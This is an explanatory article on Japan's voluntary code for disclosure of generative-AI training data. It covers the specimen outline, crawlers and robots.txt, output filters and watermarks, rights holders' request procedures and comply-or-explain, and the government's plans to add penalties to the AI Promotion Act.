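| Architecture | Transformer |
| Data types | Text, images, audio, video |
| Web crawling | Conducted |
| Private datasets | Obtained through a licence agreement |
| Public datasets | Uses structured dataset Y |
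| Synthetic data | Used, to improve safety |
| Crawler | Z-bot, collecting continuously since a stated date |
| Paywalls and robots.txt | Complies with both |
| Training logs | Kept for the duration of use |
| Output filter | Installed, to block infringing output |
| Copyright contact | Set up, with records of correspondence |

A rights holder who reads this learns that the company copies web pages, licenses some material and uses at least one public dataset. They also get the name of a crawler and somewhere to complain. They don't learn whether a particular book, song or picture is in the data, which websites the crawler visited, or how much material came from each source.

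### The model

The first two items are the model's name and its history (its release date and later changes). Many apps run on a model that another company built, so a rights holder, such as an illustrator, can use the name to identify which developer to question. The release date can rule out training on later work. A version released in March was not trained on a drawing first posted in April, although a system with web search could still find the drawing.

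The third item, architecture, also covers the hardware and software a user needs and any licences the company took from others to develop the model. Under this item, the imaginary company declines to name its licensor. If an app is built on somebody else's model, that refusal could hide the developer a rights holder is looking for. A disclosure request under Principle 2 may still reveal the developer's name.

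Under terms of use, the company states what the model is for and which uses it prohibits. The specimen prohibits any illegal use and links to the full terms.

In the sample answer on the training process, an imaginary company trains its model to predict the next word, using trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model. It then applies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences among answers to steer the model towards the kind they like. Chatbot developers have worked this way for years, so the answer would hardly distinguish one company from another.

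In its opinion on the earlier draft (*意見書*), the Japan Internet Providers Association (2026) supported the aim of transparency but objected to parts of this list, arguing that architecture and design specifications are technical intellectual property. The objection would be serious if companies had to publish the detailed design of a new model, but it has little force against an answer like "Transformer architecture", because competitors learn nothing from it.

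### The training data

Under this item, a company describes the data it used for training, validation and similar purposes. The sample answer on web crawling is "Conducted", which will be true of most large language model developers. The sample answer on private datasets isn't much more informative. A photographer whose agency has licensed its whole archive to AI companies couldn't tell from it whether this developer was one of them.

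Naming a public dataset reveals much more, because anyone can download it and search for their own work. A match would show that the developer had access to the work, but it wouldn't prove that the model was trained on it, since developers often filter a dataset before training.

A company states whether it used synthetic data and why. If another AI model produced the data, some of what that model learned from people's works may carry over, but the specimen doesn't name that model.

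The data types should include those used for RAG. Neither the English sample disclosures nor the Secretariat's Japanese ones of August 18 have a separate answer for RAG, and "text, images, audio, video" could describe almost any dataset. A newspaper worried about chatbots reproducing its articles would want to know whether the system retrieves news pages, but a company could copy the sample without disclosing this.

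### The crawlers

The company gives the name, purpose and collection period of each of its crawlers, and of any crawlers that other organisations ran on its behalf or whose data it used. This may be the most useful part of the outline for a rights holder with a website.

A crawler normally sends a name, called its user agent, when it requests a page. Web servers usually log this name and the time of each request. The illustrator with the fox drawing could therefore search the server's log for Z-bot to see whether and when it fetched the page, without the company's help.

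This check can miss visits if the crawler gave a false name or the server deleted its old logs. A recorded visit also doesn't prove that the developer kept the page after filtering. The specimen gives only a starting date for continuous collection, so the illustrator couldn't tell which version of the model used the pages from a given month. An illustrator who posts only on a social network can't see the server's logs.

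### Accountability

The accountability item covers whether people can trace decisions made while a company develops, offers or operates its system, as far as is technically possible and reasonable. It does not cover tracing a generated picture back to the drawings that influenced it.

The imaginary company keeps logs of its model evaluations for a period set by its own rules and puts its chief AI officer in charge. It divides responsibility with rights holders and users by agreement. For dealing with stakeholders and keeping documents, it cites only internal regulations that outsiders can't read. This is probably the least informative answer in the specimens.

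### The measures on collecting data

One of the nine measures is that a company should not infringe other people's intellectual property rights when it uses data, including for training. Principle 1 asks the company only to disclose its status on this measure, not to promise that it will comply. The imaginary company has a process for checking that its development and training do not infringe, and a clause on infringement in its terms of use. The measure also offers creators less than they may expect, because training that Article 30-4 permits is not infringement.

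Under the Japanese draft of August 18, AI companies should also work on using crawlers that obey other sites' access restrictions, such as paywalls, and machine-readable instructions, such as robots.txt. They should also publish their practice for each user agent and give notice of changes. The provisional English wording could make readers think that AI companies should put up paywalls themselves.

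The user agent matters because the rules in a robots.txt file identify crawlers by name. A site owner can allow a search engine's crawler and disallow one that collects training data, but only if the owner knows the second crawler's name. If the company renames its crawler without telling anyone, the old rule stops working. Google publishes a list of its crawlers and offers a control called Google-Extended that lets site operators choose whether Google uses their content for training, according to Akinai.

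Some people can't control whether their work is crawled, even when the crawler follows robots.txt. Only a website's operator can edit that file, so an illustrator who posts on a social network depends on the network's decision. Adding a rule to the file also doesn't remove pages that the crawler has already copied.

Companies should also work to avoid crawling pirate sites. In the specimen, the company reviews information from public bodies about such sites, takes steps such as excluding them, and exchanges information with rights holders' organisations. This approach relies on someone reporting the site, and pirate sites can change addresses quickly. It also misses pirated copies in datasets obtained from others. However, a company that receives these reports would find it harder to claim later that it didn't know a site was a pirate site, which could count against it in a dispute over its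 model's output.

Under the code, companies should keep training logs "for a certain period of time". A footnote in the Cabinet Office's English version cites two ministries' AI Business Guidelines, which recommend recording development, training, inputs and outputs within reasonable limits. When deciding how to record logs and how long to keep them, a company should consider how useful they would be for finding the cause of an accident and proving liability for damages.

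In the specimen, the company keeps logs for the duration of use, presumably of the model. Neither the measure nor the specimen specifies what a log should contain. An engineer's training log might record settings, error rates and dataset names but no web addresses. A company could therefore keep its logs faithfully and still be unable to answer a disclosure request.

### The measures on output

An output filter is a program that checks what a system is about to show the user. It can search text for long runs of words that match a stored collection of books or articles. It can also turn each image into a list of numbers that describes its appearance, and block a new image whose numbers are too close to those of a stored one. A developer can also block requests that name a famous character before the system generates anything.

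A filter that compares outputs with works on file can detect only copies of those works. A famous cartoon character is likely to be on file, but a little-known illustrator's fox probably isn't. The developer also has to decide how similar an output must be before the filter blocks it. A strict setting blocks lawful pictures in a common style, while a loose one lets near-copies through. The specimen answer doesn't disclose the setting or the works on file.

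Safeguards can also help a user or a company in court, but a one-line statement on a website would be weak evidence that a filter works well enough.

Companies can also mark output so that people can trace its source. The Code mentions two techniques, and the imaginary company uses both. One is digital watermarking, which puts a hidden signal into the output. In a picture, the system makes tiny changes to the pixels that people can't see but a detector can find. In text, it can slightly favour certain words, which leaves a statistical pattern. Heavy editing or paraphrasing can destroy the signal, and outsiders may not have the right detector.

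C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a technical standard for attaching a record of origin to a file. The record can list which program made a picture and what edits followed. The program computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content, and signs the record with a cryptographic key. Other software can then check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. But someone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, and some websites strip it when users upload a file.

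Both techniques can show a rights holder which system made an image, but not what the model was trained on. If the illustrator did not know which model the poster seller used, a C2PA record in the shop's image file could identify it, and the illustrator would know where to send a disclosure request. A missing mark proves nothing, because the file may have lost it or never had one.

At the August 18 meeting, panel member Yosuke Okada warned that the parts on robots.txt and watermarks could cause concern. He linked robots.txt to the debate over the EU's AI Act and said watermarking was not yet technically established. His concern about robots.txt is weak, since websites have used it since the 1990s. His concern about watermarking is fairer, and the drafters had allowed for it by asking companies to apply watermarks and filters only as far as possible.

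Companies should also tell users not to use output if they think it infringes someone's rights. The specimen includes this as a clause in the terms of use, which few users will read. A notice next to the download button would work better, and the Code allows companies to add one.

### Responsibility and complaints

The two remaining measures are about how a company organises itself. It should adopt principles for protecting intellectual property, make clear who is responsible, review the arrangement at least once a year and publish a summary. It should also set up a suitable contact point for rights holders, explain as clearly as possible what a complaint must contain, and keep records of its responses.

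The contact point is meant to provide timely and appropriate relief, but the Code sets no deadline and does not specify what form relief should take. A company could, for instance, block certain output or exclude a page from future training. The illustrator with the fox would at least have an address to write to, which not every AI company offers.

### Who can use the outline

The outline may be more useful to a company choosing an AI system than to an artist trying to find out whether a particular picture is in the training data. The Cabinet Office published public comments on the code, including one from a respondent who hoped businesses would use the disclosures to vet AI suppliers. A buyer can learn a fair amount from whether a supplier has a filter, respects robots.txt and names a responsible person, even without knowing which novels are in the data.

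Another commenter wanted a comparable format with machine-readable items, so that software could compare the answers. The Secretariat did not set such a format. Its filing form has a space for the web address of the company's disclosure but none for the answers, and each company can lay out its page as it likes, so anyone comparing companies has to read each page separately. The Code says the information is expected to become standardised as disclosures accumulate. It also describes Principle 1 as a measure for the time being and mentions future work that takes international alignment into account, which leaves room to borrow from the EU's template or California's list.

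### Trade secrets and security

The Code's exemption for trade secrets and safety and security information also applies to the outline. Because a voluntary code can't compel disclosure, in practice the exemption gives companies a reason to cite when they leave something out. A company that can't disclose part of the outline should state its reason, so readers at least know that something is missing.

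Companies have good reasons to withhold sensitive details. Someone who knows exactly how a filter works can design prompts to get round it, and someone who knows which sites a crawler relies on could plant misleading pages there. But each company decides for itself what is sensitive, and the Secretariat does not review the decision. The Code also doesn't define a trade secret. Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act protects useful business or technical information that a company manages as a secret and that isn't publicly known. By that standard, a crawler's name, which it sends to every site it visits, could hardly qualify, but a list of the pages a developer chose to keep might.

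Yosuke Okada asked whether a company could decline to disclose information because it would lose a technical advantage over competitors. The Secretariat replied that this sounded closer to a trade secret than to technical impossibility, and that companies should judge it on that basis. If companies read the trade-secret exemption broadly, it could cover a lot, because almost any detail about training data might interest a competitor. Principle 1 also has no consultation step like the one the Code expects before a company refuses a disclosure request on trade-secret grounds.

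Companies also have little guidance on how to word a refusal. Another panel member, Okumura, pointed out that the specimens contain only one example, the licensor's name, and asked for more. The Secretariat said it would be hard to add any immediately, but it would work on this alongside the planned FAQ.

### The request not to criticise

The Code also asks everyone not to immediately criticise a company just because its outline omits some items. People can still criticise a company for giving a poor reason for an omission or for disclosing almost nothing, and there is no penalty for ignoring the request.

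Accepting the Code exposes a company's gaps to the public, which it could avoid by ignoring the Code. If critics criticize every blank in the first few outlines, other companies may decide that it's safer not to file. But public criticism is also one of the few things that could push a company to fill in the blanks.

The wording also gives a company more protection from criticism for omitting an item than for admitting a shortcoming. On its face, Principle 1 allows a company with no output filter to comply by publishing that it has none, but the request does not then protect the company from criticism, because it has disclosed the item. The request does protect a company that leaves the same item blank and cites security.

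## When can someone ask whether a web page was used in training?

Under the Code, people can ask a company whether a web page was used in training if they are in or preparing legal proceedings over a work (Principle 2), or if they are users whose output resembles existing content (Principle 3). A company can follow the Code without answering anyone else, such as a novelist who is simply curious.

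### Legal claims under Principle 2

Principle 2 covers lawsuits, mediation and other legal procedures, and a lawyer can ask on a client's behalf. The proceedings must be meant to protect the person's own rights or legally protected interests in a film, a song, a manga, a computer game or similar material. The Cabinet Office's English version calls this material "works", but the Japanese draft of August 18 covers anything made of text, shapes, colours, voices, movement or images. A voice actor preparing a claim over an imitation of their voice may therefore qualify, even if the claim isn't about copyright.

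The person asking has to meet three conditions:

- They give reasons for the company to believe that they are in legal proceedings or preparing for them.
- They state what they will use the answer for, and pledge not to use it for anything else.
- They supply the web address, or a similar pointer, and explain why they are asking this company about it.

The Code doesn't define "preparing" legal proceedings. A letter from a lawyer would presumably be enough, but an artist who can't yet afford a lawyer has less evidence of preparation. The proceedings don't have to be against the AI company, so someone suing a user over a generated picture can question the developer of the model that made it.

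The Code also does not say how broadly a person may word the purpose, or what happens if they break the pledge. An illustrator who writes "to sue the seller of this poster" would probably have to ask again before using the answer against the developer. Writing "to enforce my rights in this drawing" might avoid that, although a company could reject it as too vague.

### Users' questions under Principle 3

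A user who makes a Principle 3 request gives the company the output they generated, their prompt and the address of the page with similar content. They must also make a stricter pledge not to use the answer in litigation, mediation or other dispute resolution. Principle 3 is meant to help people use what they have generated, for instance by letting them check a picture before they print it on packaging.

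| | Principle 2 | Principle 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Someone in or preparing legal proceedings, or their lawyer | Someone who generated content with the company's system |
| What they must show | Reasons to believe that they are in or preparing proceedings | The output and the prompt |
| Address they supply | Typically the page where their own work appears | The page with content resembling the output |
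| What they pledge | To use the answer only for the stated purpose | To use it only for the stated purpose, and not in litigation, mediation or other dispute resolution |
| If a provider can't answer | It names the model's developer | It names the model's developer |

Neither Principle 2 nor Principle 3 fits a user accused of infringement well. The poster seller would like to prove that the fox drawing was not in the training data, since a court might otherwise presume that the poster relied on it. Principle 2 is written for people pursuing their own rights, but the seller is defending against someone else's claim. The seller can ask under Principle 3, but the English wording would not let them use the answer in court. The Japanese draft is slightly less restrictive. It rules out using the answer to file a lawsuit or to apply for mediation or other dispute resolution, so a user who had named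 their own defence as the purpose could argue that the pledge allows it.

### An address or a work

Under both principles, people can ask about a URL but not about the work itself. Panel member Okumura found the draft footnotes on this point hard to follow. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of August 18, Okumura asked whether they meant that people can ask if a URL is included, but not if the data contain anything similar to a given piece of content, and the Secretariat confirmed that reading. The footnotes in the adopted English version exclude questions "beyond the scope" of the reference information, a phrase with no equivalent in the August draft. The Secretariat may have added it for clarity.

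An illustrator can ask only about the copies they know of, so even a series of "no" answers doesn't rule out training on a repost elsewhere. The Code calls only for checks a company can easily make, and those depend on the records it kept.

The Code's example of a Principle 2 request makes the question even vaguer. A creator supplies the address of the page that shows their work, but asks whether the website's domain was within the range of the company's crawler or among its third-party data sources. The example for Principle 3 is similar. A company could therefore answer about the website rather than the specific page and reasonably argue that it had followed the Code.

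If an illustrator's drawing is on a personal website of thirty pages, a "yes" for the whole domain is fairly good evidence that the drawing was collected, because a crawler that visited the site probably reached it. If the drawing is on a social network with hundreds of millions of pages, a "yes" for the whole network is close to worthless as evidence about that drawing. Even on a small site, a crawler may have skipped the page, or the developer may have filtered it out before training. The requester should therefore ask about the exact page as well as the domain. Principle 2 allows the narrower question, since it refers to whether the data contain the URL that the person is asking about.

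### A request about the fox drawing

Suppose the illustrator with the fox drawing decides to sue the poster seller, who made the poster with an image app. The illustrator finds the app's operator on the Secretariat's public list. The filing form asks for a responsible employee's name, telephone number and email address, but the Secretariat doesn't publish these details, so the illustrator has to find a contact point on the company's own site.

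In the request, the illustrator says they are preparing a lawsuit to stop the sales and attaches a letter from their lawyer. They say they will use the answer as evidence in that lawsuit and pledge to use it for nothing else. They give the address of the page with the drawing and the date they posted it. To explain why they are asking, they show the drawing and the poster side by side and attach the evidence that the seller used this app.

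The app's operator licensed its image model from another company and has no access to the training data, so it can't answer the request and must instead give the illustrator the name of the model's developer. (The provisional English version is garbled here and seems to apply this step to cases where the person asking is an AI company.) The illustrator then sends the same request to the developer, which searches its records for the page's address.

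The Code encourages answers that are as detailed and easy to understand as possible. In a good answer, the developer would tell the illustrator whether its own crawler collected the page or the address came from someone else's dataset, and preferably when, because the page may have changed since. If the developer copied the page in March and the illustrator added the fox in May, a "yes" would be correct, but the copy would not include the fox.

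The illustrator may also get no answer, since the Code is voluntary. Akinai reports that ABEJA, which filed on the first day, has said that, like Google, it won't answer rights holders' questions about individual URLs.

### A request about a café logo

As an example of Principle 3, a café owner uses a design app to generate a logo of a cat asleep in a teacup. Before ordering the sign, the owner searches for similar pictures and finds a cat very much like it on a ceramic artist's website. The owner sends the app's operator the logo, the prompt and the address of the artist's page. The owner also explains that the answer will help them decide whether the logo is safe to use, and promises not to use it in any legal dispute.

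If the operator built the model itself, it checks the address and replies. If it licensed the model and can't answer, it names the developer, and the owner can ask the developer instead. Principle 3 covers content that someone generated with a company's system or service. The developer's system produced the logo, so the principle applies even if the developer objects that the owner used the app and not the developer's own service.

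If the answer is "yes", it would be sensible for the owner to generate a different logo or ask the artist for permission. An owner who put up the sign anyway would find it harder to argue later that they had no reason to suspect a problem. If the answer is "no", the owner has some reassurance but no guarantee. If the two cats are nearly identical, the owner has good reason to choose another design whatever the company replies.

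### Fees, limits and delays

To prevent abuse, a company may charge a fee for requests or limit how many it accepts within a period. The Code gives no amounts, but it warns companies against fees or limits that would discourage people from asking or make them give up. A charge of 10,000 yen could easily put off a freelance illustrator who is still deciding whether to sue, even though it would matter little to a large publisher.

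Limits on requests are a bigger problem for publishers. A newspaper might want to ask about 50,000 articles, and the Code doesn't settle whether a list of 50,000 addresses is one request or 50,000. A company that accepts lists and searches them automatically could answer at little extra cost, but one that requires a separate form for each address could make asking about that many articles impractical.

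The code also sets no deadline for answers. Companies should try to reply promptly within a reasonable period and, under Principle 2, without hindering the person's legal claim. The illustrator needs an answer fairly soon, because the seller can keep selling posters while the developer considers its reply.

The Code recommends that each company publish a policy on requests, taking account of technical difficulties, cost and the purpose of the question. The Japanese draft adds that this is to avoid an excessive burden on the company. With such a policy, an illustrator could at least check the fee and likely wait before paying a lawyer to prepare the request.

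### When the company is the opponent

A company has much more freedom if the person asking is suing it or plans to. The Code acknowledges that answering may affect the company's strategy in the case, and lets the company decide how to respond. A newspaper preparing to sue a developer over training can meet all three conditions of Principle 2 and still have little reason to expect a reply.

Atsushi Okada had repeatedly raised this weakness with the expert panel. On August 18, Okada again expressed doubt about how far companies would answer voluntarily once a dispute had begun or was about to. The Secretariat replied that the AI company won't always be the defendant, and that some companies in foreign lawsuits, which it didn't name, had disclosed information without discovery, which requires each side to hand over evidence before trial.

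The Secretariat's point about defendants is fair in a case like the fox poster, where the illustrator is suing the seller, but the developer could still worry about being sued next. The illustrator's pledge gives the developer some protection, although people who haven't made that pledge may learn the answer once it is in evidence.

In the August draft, this freedom applied only to Principle 2. The Secretariat agreed with Okumura that it was unnecessary under Principle 3, because those requests come from users who ask about their own output and promise not to use the answer in litigation. But the adopted English version has the same note under both principles. This could be an accident, since the Secretariat had also promised Okumura to make the layout of the two passages match. The repeated note makes little practical difference as long as users keep their pledge.

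### What a court can order

The Code points people to two other ways of getting information, both in Japan's Code of Civil Procedure. One is party inquiry, under Article 163, which lets one side in a pending lawsuit send the other written questions about matters it needs to prepare its case. The other side is supposed to answer in writing, but there is no penalty if it doesn't. It can also refuse some questions, including those that would take unreasonable time or expense to answer. A party can question only its opponent this way, so the illustrator suing the poster seller couldn't use party inquiry to question the developer.

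Under Article 221, a party can ask the court to order someone to produce a document, and similar rules apply to electronic records. The applicant must identify the document, who holds it and what it would prove, and explain why the holder is obliged to produce it. The court can order either the opponent or an outsider to produce the document, so the illustrator could seek the developer's records even in the case against the seller. The holder can object that the document contains trade secrets, and the judges can look at it privately before deciding.

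The consequences of refusing to produce the document depend on whether the developer is the defendant. If it is, the court may accept the illustrator's account of what the document contains, which could decide the case. If the developer is not a party to the case, it faces a fine of up to 200,000 yen, a trivial sum for a large AI company. Courts therefore have the most power over a developer when it is the defendant, which is when the Code expects least of it. Principle 2 is most useful in cases like the one against the poster seller, where the developer risks less by answering and a court has less power to make it answer.

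The Code also mentions a separate procedure for rights violations on social media. Under Japan's law on online platforms, a person can ask the platform for information that identifies the sender, and then claim damages from the sender. If an anonymous account had posted the copied fox, the illustrator might need this procedure before suing anyone.

A court can order a developer to produce only documents that exist, so it can't demand a list of collected pages if the developer never kept one. An applicant who doesn't know what records a developer keeps may also struggle to identify the right one. An earlier answer under Principle 2 could help, because a developer that confirmed an address is in its data must have checked some record, and the illustrator can ask the court for that record.

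## What happens if a company declines, and could the code become binding?

A company that declines to follow the Code faces no penalty. If it has accepted the Code, it should publish a reason for each principle it doesn't follow, but no official judges whether the reason is good. A company that has never accepted the Code doesn't have to explain its decision. Officials have said they may consider legislation if the voluntary approach isn't enough, but the AI bill now in preparation covers security risks and not training-data disclosure.

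### How a company files

The company first publishes a page on its website declaring that it accepts the Code's principles. There, it describes what it does under each principle and explains why it doesn't follow any that it leaves out. It then emails the Secretariat a short form containing the page's address. According to the filing form, the Secretariat's staff check that the business is operating and that the page contains the acceptance before adding the company to the public list. The list shows the company's name, its filing date and a link to its page, Akinai reports.

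"Acceptance" is a confusing word here, because a company that accepts the Code is only agreeing to comply with each principle or explain why it does not. It can accept the Code and decline a principle on the same page. A company that answers disclosure requests therefore looks the same on the list as one that refuses them all, and readers have to open each company's page to tell them apart.

The first filers are due for their yearly review by late October 2027. The Secretariat has no duty to chase a company that forgets.

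The Secretariat also doesn't review whether a company's page is consistent with the Code, and it won't answer questions from third parties. An illustrator who suspects that a company's outline is false can't ask the Secretariat to look into it. One public comment published by the Cabinet Office asked for a way to deal with false declarations, such as a history of corrections, but the Code has no such procedure. The illustrator could save copies of the page, compare them over time and challenge the company in public.

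The Secretariat has a reasonable case for not checking companies' statements. It can't verify a statement about training data without seeing the data, and customers might mistake a partial check for official approval. But staff could check some things without access to anything secret, such as whether a page addresses all seventeen items of the outline, or whether a company that promises to set up a system has given a date.

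### What counts as an explanation

Under the Code, a company that doesn't follow a principle should explain why thoroughly enough for rights holders and users to understand. The drafters also dealt with several particular excuses, mostly in connection with disclosure requests under Principles 2 and 3:

| Reason a company gives | Is it enough? |
|---|---|
| Answering is technically impossible | Yes, if the company gives the necessary grounds |
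| The answer would reveal a trade secret or sensitive security information | It can be, but the company should first consider the request sincerely and consult |
| It has no system for handling requests | No, unless it also explains when it expects to have one |
| Its terms of service rule out an answer | No, unless it also explains why it has those terms |
| Answering costs too much | Hardly, on its own |

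At the expert panel's meeting on August 18, a member named Shin, speaking for start-ups, said that answering requests properly would be fairly heavy work and asked how far a small business could plead lack of money. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, the Secretariat replied that it would be difficult to accept cost alone as an explanation. It argued that businesses already bear the cost of following other social norms and should build this cost into their business models. It left some room for extreme cases, such as if the necessary technology were so expensive that only a handful of companies could get it.

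A small company gets some allowance on timing because it can consider its size when estimating how long its system will take. A three-person start-up could reasonably promise a system in a year, while a company with thousands of engineers would find that wait harder to justify.

The rule on terms of service is meant to catch companies that follow a principle only on paper. Suppose a company announces that it answers requests under Principle 2, but its terms limit answers to paying subscribers, so most illustrators would get no answer. Under the Cabinet Office's English version of the Code, the company must further explain why it wrote that clause, not just point to it.

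After the Secretariat distinguished trade secrets from technical impossibility, Yosuke Okada, chief executive of the AI company ABEJA, asked whether a company could still claim that a trade secret made disclosure technically impossible. The Secretariat said no, but that the company could decline on trade-secret grounds instead. Okada replied that the wording was open to debate but that either reason would count as an explanation. Citing a trade secret is probably easier for a company that wants to refuse, since it doesn't have to show that disclosure is technically impossible.

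The line between "impossible" and "not set up yet" is less clear, and nobody has the job of deciding which applies. Google declined Principles 2 and 3 partly because it currently has no reliable way to tell outsiders whether a particular address was used in training. If that is technically impossible, Google only has to give its grounds. If Google just hasn't built a system yet, it should also say when it will, and Akinai points out that it gave no date.

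A company may also be unable to answer because it discarded the URLs of the pages it collected and has nothing to search. That may be a fair explanation for a model it finished training years ago, but it is a poor one for its next model, because the company could start keeping the URLs now. The Code doesn't distinguish between the two cases, so to explain itself well, a company would need to address both without being asked.

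In January 2026, the Japan Association of New Economy complained that the standard for explanations was unclear and asked the government to collect good examples of both complying and explaining. The later draft helps by adding the sentence on technical impossibility. But a company that declines disclosure requests cannot use the Secretariat's only example of a refusal as a model.

### Declining openly or staying away

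Suppose two companies offer similar image generators in Japan, and only one files. That company publishes its outline but declines Principle 2, saying it can't search its old training data.

The first company has put its refusal in writing under its own name. An illustrator can ask an engineer whether the refusal makes sense, and quote it in a letter or a newspaper interview. A corporate customer can ask about it before signing a contract. If it later turns out that the company had a searchable database all along, the company will have to answer for its public statement. It has also accepted a yearly review, when people can ask whether anything has changed.

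If a company declines, the most the Secretariat can do under the Code is encourage it to file, with help from other ministries and industry bodies. The Secretariat does not publish a list of companies that refuse. An illustrator can still send the company a request, since the Code is written for every company within its scope, but the company has not said it will respond or explain.

A company with something to hide is therefore better off staying off the list than filing a bad explanation. The comply-or-explain approach works as intended only if customers or the government treat absence from the list as worse than a weak entry.

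A third sort of company files, promises to answer requests and then ignores them. Under the Code, it should publish an explanation. But neither the Code nor the filing form includes a procedure for removing it from the list, so its name could stay there indefinitely.

### Will market pressure work?

The Stewardship Code of 2014 and the Corporate Governance Code of 2015 use the same method, so they offer one way to test the drafters' hope that the market will reward good practice.

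Companies took part in both codes. By the end of May 2014, about three months after the Stewardship Code came out, 127 institutional investors had accepted it, and the number has since passed 300. Companies also used the option to explain instead of complying. At the end of 2015, the Tokyo Stock Exchange found that only about 12% of companies in its two main sections followed every principle of the Corporate Governance Code, so the rest had at least one departure to explain.

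The quality of the explanations is harder to judge. The Financial Services Agency sent company heads a reminder about detailed explanations in 2026, which suggests that some explanations still lacked detail.

These results may not carry over to AI, because no one can enforce the AI code the way the Tokyo Stock Exchange can enforce the Corporate Governance Code. The exchange's listing rules require listed companies to comply with that code or explain why they don't, and the exchange can take action against a company that does neither.

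The Stewardship Code is a closer comparison, since investors choose whether to accept it. But many of them manage money for pension funds, which can ask whether they have accepted the code before hiring them. The Government Pension Investment Fund, one of the largest in the world, accepted the code in 2014 and expects its outside managers to take it seriously too. AI companies may face less pressure from their customers. The people who care most about training data are often illustrators, novelists and newspapers, who may not be customers at all, while subscribers may not mind what a model was trained on if its output is good.

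False statements about governance are also easier to detect than false statements about training data. A shareholder can count the outside directors on a board, but an outsider can rarely check what is in a training set. A market can't reliably reward honest disclosure if nobody can distinguish it from dishonest disclosure.

Pressure is more likely to come from the business customers Watanabe has in mind. A publisher choosing an image generator has a reason to ask for the supplier's Code disclosures, because the publisher could be sued over the pictures. If enough large buyers asked for them, suppliers that stayed off the list would lose sales.

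The largest such buyer could be the government itself. Akinai reports that the Digital Agency is considering changes to its guidelines on the use of generative AI by government bodies, including whether to add the contents of other guidelines, such as this Code. If ministries bought only from companies that had accepted the Code, accepting it would become nearly compulsory for any company that wanted their business, even without a new law.

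On August 18, Yosuke Okada asked the government to ensure that the Code didn't become an excessive burden in the conditions for government tenders or in stock-exchange listing reviews. He said the Code was new soft law and that insisting on compliance could defeat its purpose. His concern would be reasonable if the government demanded full compliance with all three principles in a tender, since bidders would lose the right to explain why they don't comply. If it asked only whether a bidder had filed, bidders would keep that right and have little extra work.

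### Revising the code

The government can revise the Code in light of how companies respond, how well it works and what other countries do. The digital minister, Furukawa, said on October 23 that the government would monitor the filings and follow up, and that the Code would need updating from time to time.

A revision could fix several of the weaknesses described above. The government could set a deadline for answers, publish examples of good and bad refusals, or have the Secretariat remove inactive companies from the list. Fines or legal duties would require a law passed by the Diet, because a revised Code would still be soft law.

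Atsushi Okada, a lawyer on the expert panel, doubted that companies would answer voluntarily once a dispute was close, but he still thought it important to take a first step, then review frequently how the Code was working and update it promptly. The Secretariat replied that it hoped the parties would deal with requests constructively outside the courts. It said it would watch what happened and, if necessary, would have to consider legislation as well.

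That leaves room for binding rules, but the Secretariat named no date, no minimum number of companies and no share of requests that companies must answer. One public commenter had proposed a more measurable test, under which the government would start work on a law if a certain number of companies didn't follow the Code.

Officials might follow the reasoning of the government panel whose work led to the AI Promotion Act. In December 2024, Jiji Press reported, the panel concluded that legal regulation should be limited to matters on which businesses can't be expected to act voluntarily. By that standard, the case for a disclosure law would be strongest if well-known AI companies ignored the Code, and weaker if they all filed and then explained why they won't answer requests. Rights holders would be hardly better off in the second case, but the companies could correctly say that they had done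 what the government asked.

### What the AI Promotion Act allows now

The state's main tool under the AI Promotion Act is Article 16, which lets it issue guidance and advice that businesses can ignore without penalty. The article also lets the state gather information on how people develop and use AI. The state can analyse cases in which someone infringed the public's rights or interests by developing or using AI for an improper purpose or in an inappropriate way, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

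The government could probably use Article 16 in a serious copyright case. If a developer knowingly collected training data from pirate sites and its model then produced copies of manga pages, officials could study the case and advise the company to change its methods. It would be much harder to use the article against a company merely for ignoring the Code. Declining to answer an illustrator's question doesn't in itself infringe anyone's rights, and neither does training that Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act permits.

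The article has also proved weak in practice. A government working group wrote in November 2026 that some businesses had not cooperated with state surveys under it, but the group did not name the businesses or describe the surveys.

### The plan to add penalties

A supplementary provision of the AI Promotion Act requires the government to review how the Act is working and take any measures it finds necessary. The Cabinet Office set up the seven-member working group for this purpose, and it first met on October 28, 2026, two days after filing under the Code opened. Its members include both Okadas from the expert panel, who know the Code well.

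At that first meeting, one member, unnamed in the minutes, said the time may have come to use binding law for certain kinds of information disclosure. The remark came up in a discussion of how the state collects information under Article 16, so it is weak support for a law on training data. Another member warned against treating every risk as a matter for AI legislation.

The group chose the narrower approach. At its second meeting, on November 11, officials presented a grid that divided AI systems into those above a certain level of capability and the rest, and risks into certain specified ones and the rest. They saw a strong need for binding rules only where a highly capable system involves a specified risk. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else.

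The outline that followed on November 18 specified those risks as the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behavior that causes serious disruption. Providers of sufficiently capable systems would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The state could demand reports, make recommendations and issue orders. The rules would cover foreign services if people in Japan use them to a certain extent, 日本時事新聞 reports.

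A company could be penalized for refusing a demand for a report or disobeying an order, but would not be penalized simply for failing to take a safety measure. The outline set no maximum fine and no threshold for how capable a system must be.

*Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* reports that, since the bill was outlined on November 27, the government has aimed to finalise the text early and submit it to the Diet. A Chinese report citing Kyodo also says the plan covers safety measures, reports of serious accidents and penalties for companies that don't comply.

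Copyright, training data and disclosure to rights holders do not appear in any of these accounts. The working group also rejected a single law covering AI risks, and left the problems of particular fields to existing laws and guidelines. For intellectual property, these are the Copyright Act and, for now, the Code. Unless the Diet adds something to the bill, the amendment will not change the legal position of a company that ignores the Code.

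The amendment shows how quickly the government can change its mind about voluntary measures. The Act came fully into force in September 2025 without penalties, and less than fifteen months later the government was planning to add them, partly because some companies had not cooperated. Supporters of a disclosure law could also point to a lack of cooperation if companies stay off the list or refuse most requests.

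They would face more resistance, though. The working group was responding to threats to people's lives, yet it still insisted that Japan should keep promoting AI development and that regulating development itself would be inappropriate. A legal duty to account for training data would burden developers to benefit people whose consent they mostly don't need under Article 30-4. It would also have to be enforceable against companies abroad. Members of the working group warned that rules the state can't enforce overseas would weigh mainly on Japanese firms, and the same objection would apply to a law on training data.

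## How was the code drafted, and what changed on the way?

The Secretariat turned a plan for some kind of guideline into the adopted Code between October 2025 and August 2026. Most of its changes made the Code easier for companies to follow. Rights holders lost the most in the last two weeks of December 2025, before the public consultation began.

### Seven meetings, then a long pause

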